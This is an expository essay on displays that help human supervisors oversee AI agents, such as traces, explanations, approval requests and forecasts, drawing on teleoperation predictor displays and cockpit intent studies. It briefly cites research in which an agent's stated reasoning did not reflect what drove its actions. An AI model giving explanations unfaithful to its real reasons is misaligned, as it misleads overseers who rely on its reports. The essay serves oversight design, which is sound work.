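# Showing human supervisors what an AI agent may do next

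## Forecasts, explanations and the quality of an intervention

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps and takes actions such as sending messages, editing files, spending money and running code. Companies that use agents often have a human supervisor who watches the agent and can stop, correct or redirect it. What the supervisor notices depends a good deal on what the screen shows. Designers can show what the agent has done and why, or what it may do next. Engineers were weighing that choice for aircraft and remote-controlled machines decades before language models existed.

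Suppose an agent answers email for a wholesaler, and a customer asks for a copy of their September invoice. The agent has searched the shared drive, found a spreadsheet titled "Invoices September" and drafted a reply with the spreadsheet attached. The spreadsheet lists the September invoices of all forty customers, including their bank details. The agent will send the reply in a few seconds. The office manager who supervises the agent has one screen, which could show several quite different things.

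### What the supervisor could see

A trace is the record of the agent's past steps, often with the reasoning the agent wrote along the way. Here it would include the search, the files the agent opened and the draft reply. A patient reader could find the mistake in it, since it probably includes the contents of the spreadsheet. But the trace covers only the steps already taken, and the harm would come just after them. The trace's length is also a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a stream of reasoning, tool choices, tool settings and messages between components that arrives faster than a person can meaningfully review it.

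An explanation is an account of why a system did, or is about to do, something. It leaves out whatever the agent failed to consider. For example, the agent might report that it attached this file because the title matches the month in the customer's request. That is true, but the manager would not learn from it about the other thirty-nine customers. An explanation can also be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions.

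An approval request pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses one pending action, in this case sending a reply with one attachment. The timing is right as long as the request comes before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a question that follows an irreversible action as notification rather than control. The request does not show what the agent will do afterwards, and often does not show what the action will cause. The manager may see only the title of the attached file. A person also cannot answer a request for every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from this premise for long chains of actions, and recommends choosing the points of intervention by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

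A plan preview is the list of steps an agent says it will take, shown before it starts. The manager would have read "find the invoice, reply to the customer with the invoice attached, close the ticket." Nobody would object to that plan, because the error is in which file the agent picks, a detail the plan doesn't show. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes the general point that approving a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in the arguments of a step. People seem to forget this. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

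A forecast display is any display of what a system will probably do or cause. Approval requests and plan previews are narrow kinds of forecast display. They differ in look-ahead, which is how far ahead the forecast reaches, in time or in steps. The approval request shows the next step in some detail, while the plan preview outlines the whole task. A forecast can also describe an effect instead of an action. "The agent will send the spreadsheet" and "thirty-nine companies' bank details will reach an outside address" describe the same event, but the manager can see that something is wrong only from the second.

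A range display is a forecast display that shows several possible futures, or their spread, instead of one. It suits language-model agents because they choose their output partly at random, so the same agent may act differently in the same situation. A designer can build the display by copying the agent's current state into a simulated mailbox and letting the copy continue from there many times. Each simulated continuation is called a rollout. In thirteen of twenty rollouts, the copy might send the spreadsheet; in five, it might ask the customer which invoice they mean; and in two, it might forward the whole folder to an accountant whose address appears in the customer's signature.

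The manager now sees a danger that no single-path forecast would have shown, but still doesn't see the reasons or any future that the twenty runs didn't produce. If an action has a 1 percent chance of appearing in any one run, the chance that it appears in none of the twenty is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 percent. The simulated mailbox may also differ from the real one, in which case the proportions are misleading even with many runs.

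### Past and future, what and why

The contrast between "explaining" and "forecasting" mixes two separate differences. Displays differ in whether they cover steps already taken or steps still to come, and in whether they give the action or the reason for it, and all four combinations exist.

| | What | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Past | The agent searched the drive, opened two files and attached one of them. | It chose that file because the title matched the request. |
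| Future | It will send the file and close the ticket. | It will send the file because the request is still open and the title matches. |

Writers on the subject make different distinctions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review focused mainly on military uses, uses timing to separate "display transparency", a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from "explainability", a backward-looking account of the logic behind an action. However, a footnote adds that a system can give its reasons before it presents the action to anyone. Such an explanation still comes after the decision, but the supervisor can read it while the action can still be stopped.

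*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) uses "explanation" broadly, to cover what a system did or is doing, why it did so, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. The last kind is a forecast. Plans are hard to classify in this framework, because a list of steps counts as information about the present output when a planning program produces it, but as information about the future once an agent is carrying it out.

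Suppose participants who see a forecast of the agent's next action, together with the reason for it, catch more errors than participants who see neither. This result is equally compatible with the forecast producing the whole improvement, though the researchers may well report that explanations help. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary the reason while holding the forecast fixed, or the other way round.

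### The argument for forecasts

Most of the argument rests on situation awareness, which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1988. The National Academies quote her definition with its three levels marked. Level 1 is perceiving the elements of a situation, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their state into the near future. The office manager reaches level 1 by noticing that the draft has an attachment, and level 2 by realizing that the attachment covers all forty customers and the recipient is one of them. At level 3, the manager sees that the bank details will be outside the company within seconds and that no one can get them back. A trace mainly helps with level 1, and an explanation is meant to help with level 2. Without a forecast, the supervisor has to make the level 3 projection alone.

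People do this badly, at least with machines that act on their own. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws together simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots about automated cockpits. Pilots repeatedly asked what the system was doing, why it had done something and what it would do next. Crews often misunderstood what they had set the automation to do. They generally discovered the mistake from the aircraft's behavior, such as flying past the point where it should have begun its descent or through the altitude where it should have leveled off, rather than from the instruments that showed the automation's state.

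By then there might be too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found that the potential for such surprises was greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, when users have gaps in their understanding of it, and when it gives weak feedback about its activities and future behavior. An email agent that works through an inbox unattended fits that description fairly well. The comparison is imperfect because an autopilot follows fixed logic and can take only one course for a given set of inputs. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) argues that projection has become a larger job with agents that can simulate several possible next steps and revise their plans.

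Projection also takes effort. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a person who approves an agent's actions must keep in mind its goals, current state, earlier steps and plan while also anticipating unintended outcomes, and present interfaces do little to reduce this load on working memory. A forecast display takes over some of this work. It also does so early, which matters because a warning helps only while there is still time to act, as experiments with pilots and nearby air traffic have shown. A warning about the spreadsheet, for example, is of little use once the agent has sent it.

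Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, turn this into a rule for designers: users should be able to predict an automated system's future actions reasonably well, because in fast work they may have no time to recover from a surprise. It is one of fourteen rules they drew from 120 articles and revised after two rounds of comments from practitioners. They add that the rules still need testing in practice, so this one is informed opinion rather than a measured effect.

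The National Academies report that researchers disagree about whether people in demanding, time-pressed work can attend to real-time information about an AI system at all. Some think that supervisors have to rely on briefings beforehand and reviews afterwards instead. A forecast is also an inference that may be wrong. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how strongly they push the user, and rate any display that makes an inference as at least "moderately assertive". They warn that assertive but misleading interjections can substantially degrade human performance. A false alarm about one email distracts the manager from another. Perhaps worse, the manager can mistake a forecast that shows nothing alarming for confirmation that nothing is wrong. That would be overreliance, which means following a system's output when the available evidence shows that it is wrong.

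### The argument for explanations

Suppose the agent had instead justified attaching the full spreadsheet by saying that the sender is the company's auditor and that auditors may see everything. The manager knows that the company changed auditors in June. A forecast from the same agent would not have helped, because it would have predicted that some records would be delivered to the auditor. The stated reason lets the manager spot the false belief behind both the action and the forecast.

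Jalaeian and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. Automation cannot reliably detect when its model of the world is wrong. For example, an automated car with mud on its sensors may mistake a clear road for a blocked one. Someone else has to notice the error, so the display must show how the system is interpreting the situation. They also argue that explanations of particular decisions let users check whether those decisions are right.

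An explanation can also cover more cases than a forecast. A forecast of one email covers only that email. Once the manager knows that the agent treats the old auditor's address as privileged, the manager can anticipate trouble with every later message to that address, including messages that no one has simulated, and can fix the contact list. The National Academies committee similarly believes that explanations in fast-moving work mainly improve the operator's understanding for next time, while decisions in the moment depend on the real-time display. When there is time to read and think, both can inform the decision directly.

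How much of this benefit managers get is less certain. Sanneman and Shah note that knowing why a system made one decision does not necessarily let a user predict the next one. The National Academies also cite studies in which explanations raised trust, at the risk of overreliance, even when they gave the receiver no meaningful new information. If the stated reason is not the real one, the manager will check the wrong reasoning.

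The two arguments therefore depend on different conditions. A forecast has to be accurate and early enough. An explanation has to be faithful to what drives the action, and the supervisor has to know enough to see what is wrong with it. The manager who does not know that the auditors changed gains nothing from the auditor explanation, but could still recognize a leak in a forecast that lists the recipients and the contents of the file.

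### Measuring an intervention

Whether a display is any good should show in what the supervisor does with it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) breaks oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding whether to intervene, and intervening. A display can help at one of these stages and leave the rest untouched, so it makes sense to judge the result at the end of the chain. Intervention quality is how well a supervisor's stops and corrections fall on the actions that need them, in time and with the right remedy. It has four measures:

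- the share of harmful actions that the supervisor stops;
- the number of needless interventions, meaning stops or changes to actions that would have done no harm;
- timing, or whether the intervention comes while it can still prevent the harm;
- the choice of remedy.

Suspending the agent is only one of the manager's options. The manager could also swap the spreadsheet for the one invoice, refuse the email, or change the agent's access to the drive. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a similar range of remedies in medicine, where a radiologist overrides a single AI reading, a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it. Suspending the agent would prevent the leak but leave the rest of the inbox unanswered, while swapping the file would cause almost no disruption.

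Needless interventions are the hardest to count, because nobody sees what a stopped action would have done. Forecasts make this even harder, because a supervisor may step in before the agent has chosen an action. If the agent sends the spreadsheet in thirteen of twenty rollouts and the manager steps in early, the agent might still have asked the customer first and done no damage. Researchers can partly get around this by replaying the same run with and without the intervention.

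Ratings of trust, confidence or preference are much easier to collect than measures of how well people intervene, but they measure something different. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw the work of AI agents on tasks that included code with silent defects. Their confidence was about the same across the tasks, although the rate at which they detected defects varied substantially. Activity was also a poor guide to detection, because participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect.

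Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so a vote among users could select the worse display. Sanneman and Shah argue that the aim is suitably calibrated trust rather than more trust, and they treat trust and situation awareness as intermediate goals on the way to performance. Situation awareness can be tested objectively. The experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, asks participants what is going on and what will happen next, and compares their answers with the facts. This comes closer to measuring what matters, but a manager who correctly predicts that the file will go out may still allow it, assuming that the customer is entitled to it.

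### A worked example

Even the counts of stopped actions are not enough to determine which display is better. Suppose the email agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 harmful and 980 harmless, and the manager reviews them once with display A and once with display B. Display B might be a range display, which shows more possible futures and therefore more alarming ones.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
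| Harmful actions stopped, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Harmful actions missed | 8 | 4 |
| Harmless actions stopped, of 980 | 49 (5%) | 147 (15%) |
| Needed stops as a share of all stops | 12 of 61 (20%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |

Let a needless stop cost 1 and a missed harm cost *h*. The total cost is then 8*h* + 49 with display A and 4*h* + 147 with display B. Display B is better when

4*h* + 147 < 8*h* + 49,

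which simplifies to 98 < 4*h*, or *h* > 24.5. Display B prevents 4 more harms at the price of 98 more needless stops, and each of those harms has to be worth at least 24.5 needless stops to justify it. If a needless stop wastes two minutes of the manager's time, the threshold is 49 minutes. Leaking the bank details of thirty-nine companies is far above that. Sending someone the wrong opening hours is probably below it, so the better display depends on what kind of mistake the agent tends to make.

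The percentage of correct decisions alone would hide all this. The manager is right about 943 actions with display A, about 849 with display B, and about 980 by never intervening. Never intervening gives a total loss of 20*h*, which is the smallest loss only while a missed harm is less than about 4.1 times as bad as a needless stop.

The rarity of harmful actions matters as much as how serious each kind of mistake is. If the manager's percentages stay the same but only 2 actions in 1,000 are harmful, display B prevents, on average, 0.4 more harms but causes 99.8 more needless stops, and the threshold rises to 249.5. The percentages might also change. With display B, nine stops in ten turn out to be pointless, and a manager who learns this may begin to approve actions with little scrutiny, much as people do under the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

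The sum also assumes that every stop comes in time and that all needless stops are equally disruptive, but suspending the whole agent is far more disruptive than holding back one email. Timing alone can reverse the result. If 5 of the 16 harmful actions that the manager stops with display B are emails that have already been sent, display B prevents 11 harms, against 12 with display A, and leads to three times as many needless stops. Display A is then better, however harmful a leak is.

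## Predictor displays for remote robot arms and ships

An operator on the ground who steers a robot arm in orbit sees each movement seconds after commanding it. The signal takes only about 0.4 seconds to travel to low orbit and back, but *Teleoperation With Time Delay* (Penin and Matsumoto, 2002), a survey of the field, puts the usual round trip at 5 to 7 seconds, mainly because relay stations take time to process the data. Travel time alone is about 3 seconds to the Moon and back.

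A predictor display fills this gap with a computed picture of where the machine will be once it has carried out the commands already sent. It is a forecast display that covers a short time ahead, and engineers have tested it with people for longer than most other kinds of forecast display.

### Move and wait

Delay disrupts continuous control because the operator keeps correcting errors that no longer exist. For example, the gripper still appears short of the block, so the operator keeps pushing it forward after it has arrived. Penin and Matsumoto cite early experiments in which a delay of 0.3 seconds broke the coordination between eye and hand.

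Two engineers at MIT, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, measured what this costs. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple manipulation task and found that, under certain circumstances, they could predict the time needed with delay from performance measures that did not depend on it. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, explained why this works. Most operators hit on the same strategy without being told. They made a short movement blind, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. This is move-and-wait, and it makes the total time easy to estimate. In simplified form,

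*T* ≈ *T*₀ + *N*(*d* + *r*),

where *T*₀ is the time the task takes without delay, *N* the number of waits, *d* the delay and *r* the operator's reaction time. Take a job that needs 10 seconds without delay and six waits with it. If the delay is 3.5 seconds and the reaction time 0.2 seconds, the job takes about 32 seconds, and the operator spends more than two thirds of that time waiting.

Ferrell's arm could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that copied the full movement of the operator's own arm and hand. Black produced a 3.5-second delay by running one tape through two video recorders, the first recording the camera picture and the second playing it back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a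 peg, doing an easier and a harder version of each task. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay hindered operators most at the end of each task, when they had to position the object precisely.

Move-and-wait works only if the task allows the operator to pause. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, an experiment on path tracking for remote surgery, people switched to moving and pausing once the delay passed about 1.5 seconds, which kept them accurate but made them slower. When the experimenters set a pace that made pausing impossible, errors kept growing and some participants did not finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

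### The phantom robot

A predictor display tries to remove the waits. The best-known version comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990), in *The phantom robot*, drew a computer model of an industrial arm on top of the camera picture. It works like this:

1. The engineers calibrate the camera, so that the drawn arm lines up with the real arm in the picture.
2. The operator moves the hand controller. The command sets off for the real arm and also goes to the computer model.
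3. The drawn arm, or phantom, moves at once. The video behind it is still old and shows the real arm where it was.
4. The real arm receives the command and makes the same movement.
5. The video of that movement arrives, and the operator sees the real arm follow the phantom into place.

The operator can therefore steer the phantom continuously while the real arm trails behind. The operator can also check the model by pausing. Sheridan (1984), in *Review of Teleoperator Research*, described an earlier version with a simple line drawing and noted that the drawing and the video coincide if the operator holds still for one round-trip signal delay. If they don't, the operator finds out within seconds that the model is wrong.

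Bejczy and colleagues tried the phantom on a very simple tapping task and called the experiment preliminary. The phantom improved performance significantly when the delay was long and the arm was moving freely. They concluded that general three-dimensional work would need two views or a stereoscopic picture, presumably because a single flat image doesn't show how far away the phantom is.

Free movement is easier than precise positioning, though. Delay hurt Black's operators most in precise positioning, where small errors in the model also matter most. Penin and Matsumoto warn that with an imperfect model, the operator's commands may have no effect or may press the arm hard against its surroundings. Laying the phantom over the video makes such errors visible, but they add that a poor match stresses the operator. When they wrote their survey, almost all recent systems showed the prediction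 and the delayed video on separate displays.

### How much time the displays save

Sheridan reported that with delays of 1 to 3 seconds the predictor reduced completion times "by 50-150 percent reliably". A completion time can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the percentages most likely use the shorter time as their base. A task that takes 10 seconds with the predictor would then take 15 to 25 seconds without it, a saving of 33 to 60 percent.

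The figure probably comes from the work of Mark Noyes, whose 1984 master's thesis under Sheridan, *Superposition of graphics on low bit rate video*, dealt with the same technique. A later paper, *The Effects of Predictive Displays on Performance in Driving Tasks* (Matheson, Donmez and colleagues), credits Noyes and Sheridan with a time improvement of over 70 percent on simple manipulation tasks. This figure is equally ambiguous, because the percentage could be relative to the time with or without the predictor. If it is relative to the time without the predictor, the task takes 233 percent longer without it, which is well outside Sheridan's range. If it is relative to the shorter time with the predictor, the saving is about 41 percent, and the two reports agree. A saving of a third to three fifths is therefore a reasonable reading, but it is reconstructed from ambiguous figures.

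In Matheson and colleagues' experiment, twelve students drove a real rover through an obstacle course that they could see only through its camera. They were told to finish as fast as possible without hitting anything. They drove with video delayed by 3 seconds, with each of two predictor displays built on that video, and finally with live video. One predictor, the "avatar", marked the rover's estimated present position on the delayed picture. The other cropped and stretched the delayed picture to approximate the view from that position.

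Both predictors made the drivers significantly faster. Each closed at least half of the gap between the median times with delayed video and live video. Drivers always did the live condition last, so practice may have shortened their live times. If so, the predictors closed even more of the true gap. Drivers also reported less mental effort and frustration with the predictors.

Matheson and colleagues also measured accuracy by how close the rover came to the obstacles at each gate. They found no difference among the three delayed conditions, and drivers were more accurate with live video than in any of them. The instructions stressed speed, so drivers may have used any benefit from the display to go faster. Even so, a display that halves the time lost to a delay may not reduce near misses, which would matter more to a supervisor than the lost time.

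A more recent experiment predicts the result of the operator's action instead of the machine's movement. In *Intention-reflected predictive display for operability improvement of time-delayed teleoperation system*, operators poured liquid into a beaker by remote control, and the display drew a white ring on the beaker at the height the liquid would reach. The operator raised the ring to the target and stopped, and the robot finished pouring by itself. The ring responded without delay, so the operator did not have to judge a liquid level that was a second out of date.

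The error in the result differed significantly between this arrangement and direct control at constant delays of 0.8 and 1.2 seconds and, when the delay varied, at 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. Completion times varied more under direct control. However, the robot also lined itself up with the beaker and completed the pour automatically, so the forecast's share of the benefit is unknown.

### Prediction span and model fidelity

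A predictor's prediction span is how far ahead it looks, and its fidelity is how closely its model matches the real machine. Goillau's doctoral thesis at Loughborough, *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (1978), lists both among the factors that affect how well such displays work, along with uncertainty about future inputs, how quickly the process responds and how often the display updates. Goillau described the evidence for predictors as overwhelmingly favorable, but most of it came from simulations of vehicles and military systems. Few predictors were in real use, and few studies helped designers choose one design over another.

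Span and fidelity depend on each other, which is easiest to see with a ship. The crudest path predictor extends the ship's present course in a straight line. If the ship is in fact turning, the line is wrong by a sideways distance of roughly

½ *v* *ω* *T*²,

where *v* is the ship's speed, *ω* its rate of turn in radians per second and *T* the prediction span. For a ship moving at 6 meters per second and turning by half a degree per second, the error is about 24 centimeters after 3 seconds, 24 meters after 30 seconds and 94 meters after a minute. Doubling the span quadruples the error.

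A better predictor bends the line to match the present rate of turn, which removes the error as long as the turn is steady. Like the straight line, it fails just after the helmsman puts the rudder over, when the helmsman most wants to know what the order will do. A heavy ship takes time to begin turning, so the predicted path is still almost straight. To predict the coming turn, the computer needs a model of how the hull responds to the rudder, and ideally of wind and current too.

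The rover's designers could use a crude model because it had to predict only 3 seconds ahead. The model assumed flat ground, although the Moon's surface is uneven, but each prediction started from the latest video frame, so errors could not build up. Sharp turns still distorted the stretched view, and drivers' times with the two predictors differed significantly only on the part of the course with acute turns. Drivers also found the stretched view more demanding than the avatar. The distortion may be one reason, but the avatar also had the advantage of showing the rover's width.

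A longer prediction span adds a different kind of uncertainty, since the operator may do something new before the predicted moment arrives. *Predictor Displays as Training Aids in Carrier Landings* (Weller, 1983) describes a display that showed pilots the predicted position of a simulated attack aircraft as they approached a ship. The computer could not predict how the pilot would move the stick over the next few seconds, so its designers assumed that the stick would return to neutral within one second. Most of a 6-second prediction therefore depended on this assumption about the pilot.

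Six pilots flew 240 approaches each with prediction spans of 2, 4 and 6 seconds. The span made a negligible difference, and even having a predictor at all made only a small difference that was not statistically significant. Weller then reported a training study in which 56 pilots practiced with or without a predictor and then landed unaided. The best predictor group needed an average of about 85 approaches in total, the group without a predictor 114, and the worst predictor group 128. These differences were not significant either. Scores on a short flying test before the training accounted for 40 percent of the variation in the pilots' results, and the display conditions for 16 percent.

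Weller acknowledged that earlier research on aircraft had generally found stronger effects, and eight pilots per group is too few to rule out a moderate benefit. But the result is evidence against a simple rule that seeing further ahead is better. It also suggests that a predictor helps less when there is no transmission delay, since these pilots had a live view and the only lag came from the engines.

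Some things are hard to model even over short spans. Kotoku, Takamune and colleagues experimented with wrapping a wire around two posts under delay, and they note that the effects of such flexible parts are hard to estimate. If, on the other hand, the model of the robot and its surroundings were perfect, engineers could program the task in advance and do without the operator. Penin and Matsumoto call this the Roseborough Dilemma. They answer that perfect models don't exist in practice and that an approximate prediction still spares the operator mental work until the real picture arrives. The dilemma also applies to AI agents. If a forecast could identify every harmful action with certainty, the company could have software block those actions, and the office manager would have nothing to supervise.

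### The operator's own commands

For the phantom robot, the computer already has a record of every command that will move the real arm over the next few seconds, because the operator has just given them. It only has to work out how the arm will respond. It can do this from the arm's geometry, and at the slow speeds of space robots it hardly needs the arm's dynamics. No display for an AI agent can count on having the agent's upcoming commands in advance.

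An equivalent display for the office manager would show what the mail server will do with a message the manager has written. But the manager needs to know what message the agent will write, which cannot be determined from a record of the manager's own commands. The people in these experiments were also steering rather than supervising, and the experimenters mostly timed them, so the results do not include counts of harmful actions stopped or needless interventions.

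Remote control runs into the same difficulty when the delay grows to several minutes, as it does for Mars. According to Penin and Matsumoto, the most accepted method is then to let the distant machine run its own control loop while the operator supervises, changing its objectives and dealing with problems from time to time. Because the machine now makes some of the choices, a display of what it will do next would have to convey its intentions, as some cockpit displays do for nearby aircraft, or simulate how it chooses. A smaller version of the problem appears in ordinary space robotics. Many arms give way automatically when they meet resistance, to make up for errors in the model, and Penin and Matsumoto note that this can confuse an operator who is not fully aware of how the arm behaves.

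## Showing pilots where other aircraft intend to go

When a pilot sees another aircraft on a traffic display, that aircraft's computers often hold the commands that steer it. For example, its crew may have told the autopilot to level off at 17,000 feet or programmed a whole route. A data link could send this information, which aviation researchers call intent information, to other cockpits.

The idea became practically important in the 1990s, when American aviation authorities were considering "free flight". Under this scheme, pilots would choose their own routes and rely less on air traffic controllers to keep them apart. Airliners already carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which marks nearby aircraft on a screen and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. But TCAS is mainly meant to catch controllers' mistakes. It shows where another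 aircraft is and whether it is climbing or descending, but not where it is going.

A pilot can only steer around the other aircraft, which researchers call the intruder, while the office manager can stop the email agent. But both must choose whether to act on a forecast now, which is a waste if the forecast is wrong, or wait for better information and perhaps run out of time.

### Four displays and a conflict band

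Barhydt and Hansman (1997), in *Experimental Studies of the Effect of Intent Information on Cockpit Traffic Displays*, compared four displays.

| Display | What it shows of the intruder | What it uses to predict a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Position, relative altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending | Distance and closing speed |
| Rate | The same, plus its present heading and a side view | Present speed, heading and vertical speed |
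| Commanded State | The same as Rate, plus the heading or altitude at which its present turn, climb or descent will end | The same as Rate |
| FMS-Path | The TCAS symbols and a side view, plus the programmed route with the altitude at each waypoint | The same as Rate, and separately the programmed route |

FMS stands for flight management system, the onboard computer that stores the route.

The last three displays also had a conflict band. The computer extended the paths of both aircraft and checked how close they would come. If the intruder would pass within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 700 feet vertically, the computer colored the affected stretch of the pilot's own path yellow. It used red if the intruder would pass within 2 nautical miles and 500 feet. The band moved or changed shape as soon as the pilot turned, so the pilot could see whether the turn was helping. Once the band disappeared,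 the two aircraft would stay apart unless one of them maneuvered again.

The intent symbols show the intruder's predicted actions, and the band shows how those actions would affect the pilot's own flight, so the pilot doesn't have to work that out.

A programmed route doesn't fully specify how an aircraft will fly. The point where an airliner begins its descent depends on wind and temperature. Flight computers also differ in what they do when an aircraft can't meet both a speed limit and an altitude limit at a waypoint. One may slow the aircraft and miss the altitude, while another may meet the altitude and slow down later. Barhydt and Hansman instead drew straight lines between waypoints, and their simulated intruders flew in much the same way, so their forecasts were more accurate than real ones would be. They also assumed that every intruder was following its programmed route, but a real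 display would have no route to show for an aircraft whose crew was steering by hand.

The closest equivalent for an AI agent is the plan preview, but a language-model agent can depart from its plan, whereas an autopilot is built to follow its stored route.

### Earlier maneuvers

In the first experiment, eight airline pilots flew five traffic situations with each display in a simulator, without air traffic controllers. The pilots had to head for a radio beacon at 18,000 feet, stay at least 2 nautical miles or 500 vertical feet from all other aircraft, and return to their course as soon as it was safe. Four of the situations contained one conflict and the other contained two, so the eight pilots met 48 conflicts per display. Barhydt and Hansman deliberately made the situations difficult and used mirror images of them to keep pilots from recognizing repeats.

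Intent information clearly affected when pilots maneuvered. They maneuvered latest with the TCAS display, earlier with the Rate and Commanded State displays, and earliest with the FMS-Path display. The differences between these three timings were significant. Pilots maneuvered at about the same time with the Rate and Commanded State displays, so adding the intruder's target heading and altitude did little by itself to make them act sooner.

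Separation violations, in which the aircraft came too close, tended to become rarer as the displays showed more, but the overall differences were not significant. The report's abstract says only that pilots had fewer violations with the intent displays, which makes the result sound firmer than it is. It is also unclear what caused the earlier maneuvers, because the Rate display differs from the TCAS display in its heading arrows, side view and conflict band.

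More than half of the pilots found the FMS-Path display too cluttered. Overall, the pilots liked the Commanded State display best, although they acted earliest with a different one. Their preference scores, which add up to 1, were 0.46 for Commanded State, 0.26 for FMS-Path, 0.23 for Rate and 0.05 for TCAS.

### From earlier to safer

Barhydt and Hansman also grouped the conflicts by how long before the predicted violation the pilot began to maneuver. When pilots began in the last 20 seconds, more than 80 percent of the conflicts ended in a violation. That share fell steadily as pilots acted earlier, and no conflict ended in a violation when the pilot acted at least two minutes ahead.

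There is a physical reason to expect this. Suppose an aircraft flies at speed *v* and turns by an angle *θ* with time *t* left. To end up a distance *d* to the side of its original track, it needs

sin *θ* = *d* / (*v* *t*).

At 360 knots, an aircraft covers a tenth of a nautical mile per second. To move 2 nautical miles sideways, it has to turn by about 10 degrees with two minutes left, 19 degrees with one minute left and 42 degrees with 30 seconds left. With 20 seconds left, it would have to turn 90 degrees instantly, which no airliner can do. The pilot can climb or descend instead, but changing altitude by 500 feet in 20 seconds requires a rate of 1,500 feet per minute from the start.

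However, the 80 percent and the zero exaggerate the benefit, because the early and late maneuvers came from different situations. In the hardest situation, an intruder came from behind and descended through the pilot's altitude, and 48 percent of these conflicts ended in a violation. The violation was due 82 seconds after the start, so no pilot could have acted two minutes ahead, and the early maneuvers included none of these conflicts.

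Comparing displays within the same situation is a better test, since the traffic is then identical. Three of the situations are particularly informative:

| Situation | Warning from present motion | Warning from programmed route | What happened with the route display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two intruders converge | 56 seconds | 160 seconds | Pilots maneuvered 78 seconds earlier on average and had significantly fewer violations |
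| Intruder overtakes from behind | The same for both | The same for both | Pilots maneuvered at nearly the same time, with no significant gain |
| Intruder changes its route toward the pilot | About 2 minutes | About 3 minutes | Pilots maneuvered earlier, but only 1 of the 32 conflicts across all four displays ended in a violation |

The extra warning helped when pilots would otherwise have had less than a minute. When they already had two minutes, a third minute made them act sooner but not noticeably more safely. Seeing the whole route did not help in the overtaking case, where it gave no earlier warning. Barhydt and Hansman concluded that the timing of the band's appearance mattered more than how much intent the screen showed.

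### Dodging an aircraft that would have leveled off

In one situation, designed to test for needless maneuvers, an intruder descended toward the pilot's altitude but leveled off 1,000 feet above it, where it posed no danger. Many pilots never met this intruder because they had already turned away from a different conflict further ahead. Those who did meet it usually dodged it. They did so in 5 of 6 cases with the Commanded State display, which showed the altitude at which the intruder would level off, and in 4 of 4 with the FMS-Path display. They dodged it just as often with the displays that didn't show its intentions.

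The display may be the cause. Barhydt and Hansman did not let the computer cancel an alert on the basis of a planned level-off, because a real conflict could then develop unnoticed if the intruder failed to level off. The band therefore stayed on the screen until the intruder began to level off. Until then, the pilot saw two contradictory forecasts, one based on the intruder's present motion and the other on its intentions, and only the first had a warning color. The pilots may have missed the planned altitude, distrusted it or simply reacted to the band.

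It would be harsh to call this a mistake, because an unneeded turn wastes a little time, whereas trusting a level-off that doesn't happen could kill everyone aboard. Still, this was the only event in the experiment where intent information could have prevented a needless maneuver, and it did so in one of ten cases.

### Showing intent and raising an alert

The second experiment was meant to separate the effect of the intent symbols from that of the conflict band. Eight other airline pilots used the TCAS display and the Commanded State display, each in three versions: without a band, with a band that appeared at most two minutes before a conflict, and with a band that appeared as soon as the computer projected any conflict. There was no side view. Four new situations gave 32 conflicts for each of the six combinations of display and band.

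Each of the five enhanced versions led to significantly fewer violations than the plain TCAS display. But a second analysis, which tested the overall effects of the intent symbols and the band, found that neither significantly affected violations. Both findings can hold if either addition helps but adding the second helps little more. For example, if pilots had violations in 50 percent of conflicts with the plain display and 30 percent with every other version, the average would be 37 percent for the three TCAS versions and 30 percent for the three Commanded State versions. A study of eight pilots would be unlikely to detect such a small difference. Barhydt and Hansman describe roughly this pattern, but the evidence for fewer violations is still weak. The evidence for earlier maneuvers is stronger, since both additions had a significant overall effect on timing.

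The two additions helped in different situations. The intent symbols made a significant difference only with the intruder that overtook the pilot's aircraft and descended, probably because pilots could see the danger from its commanded altitude. The band made a significant difference only when an intruder responded to the pilot's evasive maneuver by turning, climbing or descending to create a new conflict. The pilot then had to notice quickly that the situation had become worse, and the band may have been faster to read than arrows and numbers.

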